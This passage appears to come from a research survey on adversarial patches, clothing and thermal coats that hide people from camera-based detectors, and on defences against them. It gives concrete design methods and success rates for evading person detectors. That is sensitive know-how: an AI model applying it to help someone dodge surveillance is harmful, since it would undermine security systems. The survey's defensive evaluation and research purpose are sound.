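A pattern designed to fool one of the two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, rarely fooled the other. In digital tests, the pattern made for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in 10% of frames, and the one made for Faster R-CNN hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 13%. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a pattern to fool both.

The obvious method is to minimise the average of the two losses, but the program can then make most of its progress on the easier detector. They used min-max optimisation instead, which keeps shifting weight to whichever detector the pattern currently fools least:

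minimise over δ, maximise over w: Σ wᵢ Lᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) ‖w − 1/N‖² + λ · TV(δ)

Here δ is the pattern, Lᵢ is its loss on detector i, N is the number of detectors, and the weights w add up to 1. The term with γ penalises uneven weights. If the current pattern has a loss of 0.2 on YOLOv2 and 0.6 on Faster R-CNN, and γ = 1, the value the researchers used, the best weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the next change to the pattern mainly targets Faster R-CNN. A very large γ would keep both weights at 0.5, which averages the two losses equally. With γ = 0, all the weight would go to the detector with the higher loss.

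On Faster R-CNN, the min-max pattern succeeded in 47% of digital frames, compared with 32% for the average. On YOLOv2 it did slightly worse, with 53% instead of 60%. The min-max pattern therefore has a better worst case, but shirts made for one known detector did much better, reaching 61% on Faster R-CNN and 74% on YOLOv2. This approach also requires white-box access to both detectors, so it helps only someone who knows that a building uses one of the two.

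### Testing transfer more widely

Wu and colleagues tested transfer across many more detectors. They measured average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors that takes into account both missed people and false detections at every possible cut-off. A perfect detector scores 100, and a lower score means a stronger attack. These are some of their results for patches pasted onto people in photographs:

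| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Designed on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Designed on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Designed on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |

The patch designed on YOLOv2 worked better against this version of Faster R-CNN than the patch designed on Faster R-CNN itself, while transfer in the other direction was weaker. Part of the effect comes from covering the body, whatever the pattern. A plain grey rectangle lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 82.2 to 50.0, so 50.0 is the fair baseline for a designed patch.

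Most of this transfer disappeared when the patterns were printed on paper or cloth. The researchers photographed people holding posters at 15 locations, then a person wearing eight different printed garments at ten locations. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well on other detectors. Xu and colleagues also found weak transfer. The FCOS detector was easy to fool with a poster but hard to fool with a shirt, possibly because a printed shirt looks more like the clothes in its training pictures.

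Wu and colleagues ran two tests to find out what the patterns depended on. The YOLOv2 poster worked poorly when they held it upside down, so its effect was not due to bright colours or busy texture alone. They also made paper dolls by dressing printed photographs of people in small printed patches. The dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the large posters did. The researchers concluded that the patterns worked less well in the physical world than in digital images mostly because the camera compresses the image and reduces it to coarse pixels.

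Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines but, unlike Xu and colleagues, found that they made the pattern less effective, both on posters and on shirts. They thought the extra distortion made the optimisation too difficult. A likely reason for the different results is that Xu and colleagues fitted their splines to folds recorded on real shirts, while Wu and colleagues crumpled the pattern at random. Optimising a pattern for folds that never occur in cloth may make it less effective on real ones.

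### Patterns that work from every side

A print on the chest does not hide the wearer from a camera behind them. In 2022, Hu, Huang and colleagues tried to make cloth that works from any direction, in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Covering a garment with copies of an existing patch is not enough, because the camera then often sees the right half of one copy next to the left half of another. The average precision of YOLOv2 fell to 35.2 when they pasted the whole patch of Thys and colleagues onto people, but was 82.7 when they pasted random cuttings from a sheet tiled with that patch.

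They therefore looked for a texture from which any cut piece would work. First, they trained a generator that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern, applying the same rule at every position so that no part of the cloth matters more than another. They then searched for one small block of input numbers that gives the strongest pattern when repeated. The search treated the block's left edge as joined to its right and its top as joined to its bottom, so repeating the block produces seamless cloth of any size. Random pieces cut from this texture lowered average precision to 36.2, almost as low as the whole patch did.

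A tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in a full circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. Over the whole turn, YOLOv2 had an average precision of 35.9 on people in the new texture. On people in shirts with the pattern of Xu and colleagues it scored 100, the same as on random colours. The comparison puts the older design at a disadvantage, because Hu and colleagues copied it from the published paper and Xu and colleagues had trained it on other videos. It still shows that a success rate measured from the front is a poor guide to how well a pattern works when the camera may be anywhere.

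Larger garments hid their wearers more often. Averaged over nine cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, the dress hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89.3% of images, the T-shirt in 77.1% and the skirt in 28.7%. The texture nearly always worked from the front and back, but less often from the side, where less of it is visible. Textures designed for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN succeeded against those detectors in 70.1% and 93.0% of images, although Faster R-CNN had been the harder detector to fool in the T-shirt experiments. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that a texture made for one detector did not transfer very well to others, and that it became less effective farther from the camera.

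Another approach is to simulate the wearer in three dimensions. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) accounted for curvature, wrinkles, viewing angle and covered areas when designing printed clothes against YOLOv2. Its best success rates in physical tests were 100% for people standing still and 77% for people moving. In 2022, Hu and colleagues doubted that existing software could model the natural movement of cloth well enough, but a year later several of the same researchers used 3D models to design camouflage clothing. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of adversarial textures that can blend into everyday clothing. Because camouflage is a familiar fashion, a guard has less reason to examine it than a large blurred picture.

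### Clothes for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so printed colours do not help against it. The clothing has to control how much body heat escapes through each part. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, did this with 36 squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, each 6 cm wide. The squares block body heat, so they appear black to the camera. The researchers fixed them inside an ordinary sunscreen coat, so people nearby saw nothing unusual.

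The attacker has far fewer values to adjust than with a print. The patch of Wu and colleagues had 112,500 (250 × 150 pixels in three colours), while the coat has 108, because each square has a horizontal position, a vertical position and an angle. To set these values, the program renders a digital figure wearing the coat from a random direction, pastes it into a thermal street scene and runs the detector, YOLOv9. It then adjusts the squares to lower the score of the best box on the figure. A second term in the loss keeps the squares from overlapping. Clothes look different to a thermal camera by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, so the researchers photographed the coat in all four conditions and switched between the resulting surfaces at random during training.

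Eight volunteers wore the coats, turning on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera. The percentages are shares of the images in which YOLOv9 missed them at a cut-off of 0.7:

| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| 36 squares placed at random | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| 36 squares placed by the program | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The insulation alone accounts for a small part of the effect, and the calculated layout adds about 54 percentage points. More insulation would not have helped. In simulation, success rose from 22.38% with six squares to 86.38% with 36, then fell slightly to 83.73% with 60. An earlier study by the same group had found that fully insulated clothing has only a weak effect, presumably because a uniformly dark figure still has the outline of a person. The coat works less well in hot weather, because above about 30 °C the squares become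 nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades from the image.

Some systems combine a thermal camera with an ordinary one, so the wearer has to control both colour and heat. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, divided a shirt and trousers into squares 25 mm wide, each made of either printed fabric or aluminium film. The attacker can choose the fabric's colour, but its warmth comes from the body. The film's colour and thermal appearance are both fixed. A program chooses the material for each square as well as the colours. At each step, it adjusts only the colours of about 70% of the squares, picked at random, and only the material of the rest.

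In simulation, the clothes evaded the detectors they were designed for in 99.6% of images on average. In images of five volunteers wearing them, taken from all sides at 2 to 15 metres, the average fell to 71.0%. The detectors in this test also missed people in ordinary clothes in 9% to 20% of images, so the adversarial clothes account for somewhat less than 71%.

That average includes two separate YOLOv11 detectors, one for each camera, which missed the wearer in 61.2% of ordinary images and 64.4% of thermal ones. If an alarm sounds when either detector finds someone, the wearer has to evade both at once. This would happen about 39% of the time if the misses were independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 61%, depending on how often the misses coincide.

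How well the clothes worked on systems they were not designed for depended on how those systems combine their two pictures. In digital tests, clothes designed for one detector that merges the pictures at the start worked 95.4% of the time on another detector of that kind, but only 1.0% of the time on the YOLOv11 pair. A pattern designed using several kinds of system at once succeeded in 76.4% to 99.0% of images on four systems that were not used to design it.

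*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothes meant to fool both visible-light and infrared cameras, but only when the wearer chooses. The clothes have a plain black outer layer that turns transparent when a heating layer warms it above 30 °C, revealing the pattern underneath, and turns black again as it cools. This eases the usual conflict between fooling a camera and looking ordinary, because the wearer could walk past a guard before turning on the heat.

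### Patches from 2025 and 2026

Research on printed patches has continued alongside work on clothing. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the loss of detail with distance. A patch farther from the camera takes up fewer pixels in the image, so neighbouring colours mix and fine patterns vanish. The method groups the patch's pixels into thousands of small regions, each a single colour, and adjusts the regions' colours and boundaries during training. This produces flat areas with hard edges, which survive shrinking better than the gradual colour changes produced by total variation.

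The researchers compared patches by showing them on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that pose, clothing and light stayed the same. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. The new patches lowered YOLOv2's scores more than the patch of Thys and colleagues did at most distances and angles, though the results were erratic, and all the patches tended to weaken with distance. With real people, both the new patch and the older one usually failed when the wearer turned or moved the patch away from the centre of the body.

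The patches were much less effective against detectors that the program had not used, even in image files. The better of the two new patches reduced the average precision of YOLOv2, which the program had used, from 100 to 16.28. With the same patch, the scores for other detectors were 33.91 for the smallest version of YOLOv5, 50.61 for DETR, which uses a different type of network, 71.11 for Faster R-CNN and 77.83 for the largest YOLOv5. Bagley and colleagues also tested physical transfer, but considered the results too poor to report.

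Yan and colleagues tried to improve transfer between detectors by attacking three parts of the detector at once. Their patch, TriPatch, lowers the person scores, pushes the predicted boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes overlapping boxes. They designed and tested patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. In image files from the INRIA collection, patches trained and tested on the same detector reduced average precision to 0.89 on YOLOv2, 6.95 on YOLOv9 and 28.40 on Faster R-CNN. Average precision stayed below 45 for every combination of training detector and target. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which detector is the target, so it is unclear how well particular pairs transfer. For YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, average precision is 1.15 in one direction and 44.25 in the other.

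The paper describes an attacker who has black-box access and sees only the detector's final output. However, the program uses gradients from a detector to design the patch, so this description fits only the tests on detectors that were not used in training. The physical tests also cover a narrow range of distances and angles. Volunteers wore a patch 24 cm wide at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, the last of which Yan and colleagues call far range. They faced the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. At seven metres, where Xu and colleagues found that the camera could no longer capture their print, the patch would have to be 1.12 metres wide to look as large as it does at 1.5 metres.

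Even digital scores are hard to compare across papers. Three of these papers tested the patch of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv2 with INRIA pictures, each counting the detector's performance without a patch as 100. Hu and colleagues obtained an average precision of 35.2, Bagley and colleagues 24.97, and Yan and colleagues 5.66. Differences in image size, patch size or placement could explain the spread. If different researchers tested them, a new patch that scores 16 may be no better than an old one that scores 25.

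## Defences and attackers who know about them, 2019 to 2026

Most of the researchers who made these glasses, shirts and coats tested them on undefended systems. Anyone who adds a defence has to decide what it should stop, such as faint changes to every pixel or one small sticker, so the defence has its own threat model. An attacker can get past it with a kind of change the designer did not plan for. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, can also compute a pattern against the defence and the recognition system together.

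### Training on the wrong attack

In adversarial training, a network learns from altered pictures with correct labels. The training program solves

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f(x + r), y) over all r in R ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The part in brackets is the attacker's untargeted goal, so the network learns to resist the changes in R. In most early work, R held changes of a few brightness steps to every pixel.

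Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether defences against faint changes to a picture also work against glasses and stickers. They took photographs of ten people and drew on glasses frames of the shape used by Sharif and colleagues, with patterns calculated to mislead the network. Under strong attack, even the best network trained on faint changes recognised fewer than 40% of the faces. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, recognised under 20%. The trained networks did resist the attack they had trained for. When an attack changed every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, the undefended network got every face wrong, while one of the trained networks recognised 73.62%.

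The researchers then trained networks on a different R, in which the attacker may fill one rectangle with any pattern. For each training picture, the program slid a grey rectangle across the image to find where it did the most damage, then computed a pattern to fill it. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture. The table shows the share of faces that each network recognised when the attacker pasted on a square patch.

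| Patch, as a share of the picture | No defence | Trained on faint changes | Trained on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |

Against small patches, training a classifier on images with faint changes was worse than no defence. Training on images with rectangles added worked well against patches up to one and a half times the size used in training, but mostly failed at 25%.

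Training on rectangles also helped against shapes that were not in the training data. On 40 pictures of stop signs with calculated stickers, the undefended network classified 25% correctly, the one trained on faint changes 42.5%, the smoothed one 62.5% and the one trained on rectangles 90.5%. Training on rectangles also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 98.69% to 92.51%. All these attacks were digital, and real stickers would probably do less damage.

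### Finding the patch and removing it

A calculated patch is usually busier than its surroundings, and some defences use this to find it before the picture reaches the detector. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) tones down areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi paints over areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a second network to mark the patch's pixels, then removes the marked shape. If the patch covers only part of the chest, the detector can then still find the person from the head, arms and legs.

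An adaptive attacker needs a gradient through the removal step, but this step often has none because the software either removes a pixel or keeps it. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the removal normally but computed the gradient as though it had left the picture unchanged. Against a defence that uses a separate patch detector, they added a term to the loss so that the pattern would also evade that detector.

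In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested removal against such attackers by measuring the average precision of the Faster R-CNN detector. On people carrying a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues, the undefended detector scored 37.3. Jedi raised this to 64.4 and SAC to 57.1, but LGS lowered it to 24.1. On people wearing clothes covered in the repeating texture of Hu and colleagues, the detector scored no higher than 4 with any of the three defences.

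### A guarantee up to a set size

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one. Certified defences avoid this by proving, for a particular picture, that no patch within stated limits can change the answer. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) assume an attacker who knows everything about the network and the defence and can put any pattern in one square anywhere in the picture, up to a size the defender has chosen in advance.

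The defence hides parts of the picture behind blank masks, spaced so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. Masks m pixels wide that start every s pixels cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. On a strip of six pixels, for example, one of three masks over pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 always covers a patch two pixels wide.

Suppose the strip shows a stop sign and the patch is on pixels 1 and 2, so that only A hides it. Suppose also that the network classifies the clean strip as "stop" whichever one or two masks cover it. The software classifies the strip under each mask in turn, and the attacker has three possibilities:

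1. **Make all three answers wrong.** This is impossible, because A hides the patch and gives "stop".
2. **Make B and C say "speed limit", outvoting A.** The software tests the minority answer by adding each mask in turn on top of A. The patch is already hidden, so the answer is "stop" every time. The software accepts a minority answer that passes this test, and returns "stop".
3. **Make only B say "speed limit".** The software tests B in the same way. Adding A hides the patch and changes the answer to "stop", so B fails the test. The software returns the majority answer, "stop".

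The proof requires the network to classify the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. To certify a labelled test picture, the software tries them all, which takes 666 combinations for the usual 36 masks. On ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the best version classified 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. It certified 62.1% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% against one covering 8% and 20.5% against one covering a quarter.

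The guarantee also depends on the number and shape of patches. Masks designed for one square give no guarantee against two. Even with masks designed for two patches, Xiang and colleagues certified only 45.8% of 500 test pictures against two squares each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one square covering 2%.

Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, because the check needs the correct label. A camera in use has no label for a new picture, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case and reports a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet pictures that contain a 16-pixel patch. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using a single round of masks, but still assumes that the defender knows the patch size.

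PatchCleanser's masks can hide the part of a road sign that identifies it. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign, for example, covers the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser with a normally trained network certified only 4.8% of sign pictures against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the network on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised the figure to 60.0%.

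*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, notes that larger patches need larger masks. A mask that covered a whole outfit would hide most of the person, leaving little for a detector to find.

### Training detectors on patches and faint changes

Li and colleagues' main contribution is PBCAT, a form of adversarial training for detectors that combines two kinds of change to the training images. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random place inside its bounding box. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes should do the most harm. It also changes every pixel in the image by up to 4 steps out of 255.

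These are the average precision scores for Faster R-CNN against attackers who knew the defence and had full access to the detector:

| Training | No attack | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone barely helped, with scores of 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8 against the three attacks. Larger training patches did not solve the problem, and in a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width cut the score against the repeating texture from 50.8 to 24.6. The researchers suspect that a large patch hides too much of the object for the network to learn from. Faint changes can cover the whole body and still leave the person visible, which may be why they help against adversarial clothes.

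The gains varied across detectors. DN-DETR, which has a different architecture, scored only 16.8 against the repeating texture after the same training. For a physical test, Li and colleagues ran the defended Faster R-CNN on four existing videos of people in adversarial clothes. The detector found the wearers in most frames, but nobody had designed those clothes to defeat PBCAT.

### One set of clothes against nine defences

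Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, first tested patches of different sizes against Faster R-CNN protected by Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. At the standard patch size, the protected detector scored above 53 even against a patch designed to beat FNC, while the undefended detector scored 37.3 against an ordinary patch. This advantage disappeared when the patch was one and a half times as wide. The protected detector still scored above 60 against patches designed without knowledge of FNC, so testing only with those would have made the defence look sound at every size.

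A huge board is too conspicuous to carry, so the researchers designed a shirt and trousers instead. They worked on a 3D model of a person and used three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: one undefended, one trained on faint changes and one with FNC. For comparison, they made another set using only the undefended detector. Two men wore the clothes and turned in a circle on video. The percentages are shares of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

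| Defence | How it works | Clothes designed for the undefended detector | Clothes designed for three detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint changes | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Removes areas with high entropy and sharp contrasts | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | Adds a calculated frame around the picture | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | Tones down sharp contrasts | 28.12% | 82.81% |
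| Jedi | Paints over areas with high entropy | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | Finds and limits unusual signals inside the network | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | Marks and removes patches with a trained network | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained detector | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals inside the network | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The attacker's knowledge made the most difference to adversarial training. This defence stopped nearly all of the clothes designed without it in mind, but missed the wearer in about two-thirds of frames when the designers had taken it into account. They had accounted for only two of the nine defences, and the clothes defeated the other seven without being designed against them. Clothes designed specifically against one of those seven might work even better against it.

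Defences against small patches make several assumptions that fail for clothes. Removing the pattern works only if enough of the person remains, and removing a shirt and trousers leaves little more than the head and hands. A network trained to find square patches relies on finding a bounded object, but a printed outfit has no edge separating the pattern from the person. SAC and NAPGuard had miss rates identical to those of the undefended detector, which suggests that they did not detect the clothes as an attack. A larger pattern also gives the attacker more to adjust.

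The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on and less of the pattern was visible. From the front, all of them missed the wearer in more than 80% of frames. The study tested only two men, of similar build, and does not report miss rates for them in ordinary clothes.

The results also weaken Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are sufficient because printing makes attacks less effective. Jedi had the best score of the nine defences, though only 17.24, against the digital version of the clothes designed for three detectors, but it came fifth against the real clothes.

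### Blurring areas of high contrast

The defence that Zhang, Chang and colleagues proposed in April 2026 looks for unusual contrast at several scales. It computes three differences for each block of four neighbouring pixels, with a and b above c and d. One of them, (b + d − a − c) / 2, compares the right side with the left. If the left pixels have a brightness of 0.2 and the right ones 0.8, the result is 0.6, while a uniform block gives 0. The defence then combines the blocks into a coarser picture and repeats the calculation. It blurs any area where the contrast, averaged over neighbouring blocks, exceeds a threshold (0.17 at the finest scale).

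At coarse scales, the outline of a distant person can exceed the threshold. The program therefore runs the detector on four versions of the picture, one unblurred and three blurred at progressively coarser scales, and merges the boxes. This makes detection about two and a half times slower.

The researchers tested their own defence against three adaptive patch attacks. The first and simplest followed the gradient through both the blurring and the detector. The second added a contrast penalty to the loss. The third restricted the patch to brightness values between 0.415 and 0.585, so that no difference could exceed the threshold. This low-contrast patch was the most effective against a normally trained detector, lowering its average precision to 58.78, but a detector trained on faint changes scored 92.71 against it. The combined defence did worst against the attack with the contrast penalty,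 but still scored 88.00.

The combination also recovered much of the loss caused by clothes. Against adaptive attacks in digital tests, it scored 70.08 on the repeating texture and 54.64 on camouflage clothes. Training on faint changes alone scored 29.08 and 39.59, and blurring alone scored 15.86 and 4.71. The combination beat PBCAT's published scores on patches and the repeating texture, but not on camouflage, whose limited colours produce less contrast.

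The physical test, by contrast, did not use an adaptive attacker. The researchers used existing videos of clothes designed for an undefended detector, and the combined defence scored 100 on both kinds. Training on faint changes alone had already scored 99.01 and 100, so this test provides very little evidence that the blurring helps. PBCAT, the nine-defence study and the spectral defence all come from Xiaolin Hu's group at Tsinghua University, and another group might find an attack that the designers did not think of.

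### Checking for a real face

Many face recognition products have a different kind of defence, called liveness detection or, more broadly, presentation attack detection. It checks whether a real, unobstructed face is in front of the camera, while the recognition network identifies whose face it is. Some products prompt the user to blink or turn their head. Others examine depth, skin texture or reflections, sometimes with an infrared camera.

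A photograph fails such checks because it is flat, cannot blink on request, and reflects light differently from skin. A mask has depth, but its material and stiffness can give it away. In both cases the whole face is artificial, so there is plenty of evidence. Someone in printed glasses has real skin, depth and movement, and the frames cover little of the face. The check can correctly conclude that a live person is present, and the network can still give the wrong name.

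A check for obstructions is more useful here. An operator can refuse to run a comparison until the user removes hats and glasses. At a door, this would stop many printed accessories but not make-up. Software can also look for flat paper on a face, though the 3D-printed pieces used in the AT3D attack got past such checks.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines a presentation attack broadly enough to include wearing printed glasses, whether to impersonate someone or to dodge recognition. Its part on testing calls for separate results for each type of artefact, because a product that stops every photograph may accept many masks. The standard sets no pass mark, but the FIDO Alliance requires that a system accept no more than 7% of impostors who present an artefact. Laboratories usually test with photographs, screens and masks that copy an enrolled person's face, so a pass is little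 evidence that a product can resist a pattern computed against its own network. A pass also doesn't show that the product resists dodging, because the limit counts only impostors whom the system accepts.

A failed check also has different consequences at a door and on a watch list. At a door, the system refuses entry to anyone wearing a suspicious accessory, so the impostor's attempt fails. A watch-list camera that discards a suspicious face produces no match, which is what a dodger wants, unless the operator treats the failed check as a reason to send a guard.

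## Whether these threat models describe real attackers, 2018 to 2026

An adaptive attacker, who computes a pattern against both a detector and its defence, is a demanding test of that defence, but the test does not show whether such attackers exist outside laboratories. Since 2018, several groups of researchers have argued that most published threat models do not describe any specific real attacker.

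### Who needs a change that nobody notices?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the attackers that papers on defences assume. Well over fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker is given a random input, may change it only slightly, and wins if the system gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers bound by such rules, and sorted the attackers they found by which inputs each can give the system.

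| What the attacker can show the system | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Someone illegally streaming a boxing match, who can crop or re-film it |
| Anything that looks ordinary to people nearby | A banned person who walks past guards in disguise |
| Anything that delivers a required content | A spammer with an advertisement, or the author of a virus |
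| Anything at all | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone |

They found no product or service that an attacker could defeat only with undetectable changes. A subtle change may work for longer or be easier to deny, but an attacker who cannot make one will use a more obvious one or start from another picture.

Attackers often have an easier option that involves no machine learning. Altering a stop sign so that a car misreads it takes skill and may fail on the car's actual software. Knocking the sign over requires no skill or software and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing ones.

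Gilmer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the printed glasses of Sharif and colleagues. If a guard compares the visitor with the photograph that the system returns, glasses that fool only the network are useless, and an intruder would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both the guard and the network. If the guard makes no comparison, the intruder only has to look ordinary and has no reason to keep the change small. The prosthetic disguise is a guess about what a sensible intruder would choose and does not come from a recorded break-in. The complaint about tiny changes mostly does not apply to glasses, hats and shirts, because their designers allowed large, visible changes, but the objection that something simpler would work still applies.

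An attacker can even succeed without altering an image, by finding one that the system already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. It becomes easier when a defence reduces accuracy on ordinary images, as training on rectangular patches did for road signs.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed about how to count such errors. In his view, security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. A pair of glasses that works every morning is more useful to an intruder than many scattered errors. He proposed choosing between models based on how often attackers are likely to appear. In the paper's example, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers.

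### What security companies see

At a research seminar in July 2022, attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". Some participants then looked for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

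They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

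Facebook's spam filter poses a different obstacle by limiting what attackers can learn from queries. It has four layers, and the early ones, not all of which rely on machine learning, block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the filter with many queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter's response is also delayed, so a spammer may never learn which message caused it. Black-box searches that need hundreds or thousands of answers depend on far more feedback than this filter gives.

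Real attackers may also measure the cost of an attack differently from researchers. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Researchers who count only queries would rate the winner's attack as more efficient, but a criminal who pays for people's time might not. Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 gave any cost in money.

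This is good evidence about phishing and spam, where changing a page or a message takes almost no effort, but weaker evidence about cameras, which none of the three case studies covered. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. The absence of reported cases is especially weak evidence that dodging doesn't happen. If a camera fails to recognise a wanted person, no alert sounds and nobody has an incident to report, whereas an impersonation may leave a victim or missing money.

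Interviews with people who run machine learning systems have revealed attacks, but not sophisticated ones. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of semi-automated fraud against systems in use. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

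An attacker can compute a pattern without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats. Kaznacheev and colleagues built their forehead patch in a similar way, using only similarity scores. Even if the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is true, it does not rule out such a search.

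### Planning for attackers who improve

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, agree that most companies have better uses for their money than training attack-resistant models. They reach this conclusion with a simple model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making the model resistant. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, a mistake costs the same whoever causes it, and training is free, the resistant model is worth having when

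z < A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the resistant model is justified only if it loses at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If a mistake caused by an attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the same equations would justify a loss of about 48 points. An operator therefore has to estimate how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, but public records give little reliable information about either.

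Raff and colleagues think the threat still deserves attention, because computed attacks may become the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary security flaws. They expect this to happen sooner for governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models. The argument for white-box testing is based on similar caution.

Gilmer and colleagues also defend attack research on scientific grounds. If a harmless-looking change completely alters a network's answer, people need to know what the network has learned, whether or not a criminal would exploit it. The patch that made a classifier see a toaster in a scene with a banana is useful for this reason, even if no attacker ever uses it. But researchers with this aim need not describe the result as a security risk, and Gilmer and colleagues ask only that they make clear whether they are studying security or what networks learn.

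### A tax fraud and two exercises

The best-documented crime against a face recognition system involved no printed pattern. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists it as "camera hijack attack". According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people who had been operating since 2018. The pair used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices, which required getting past the tax platform's face check.

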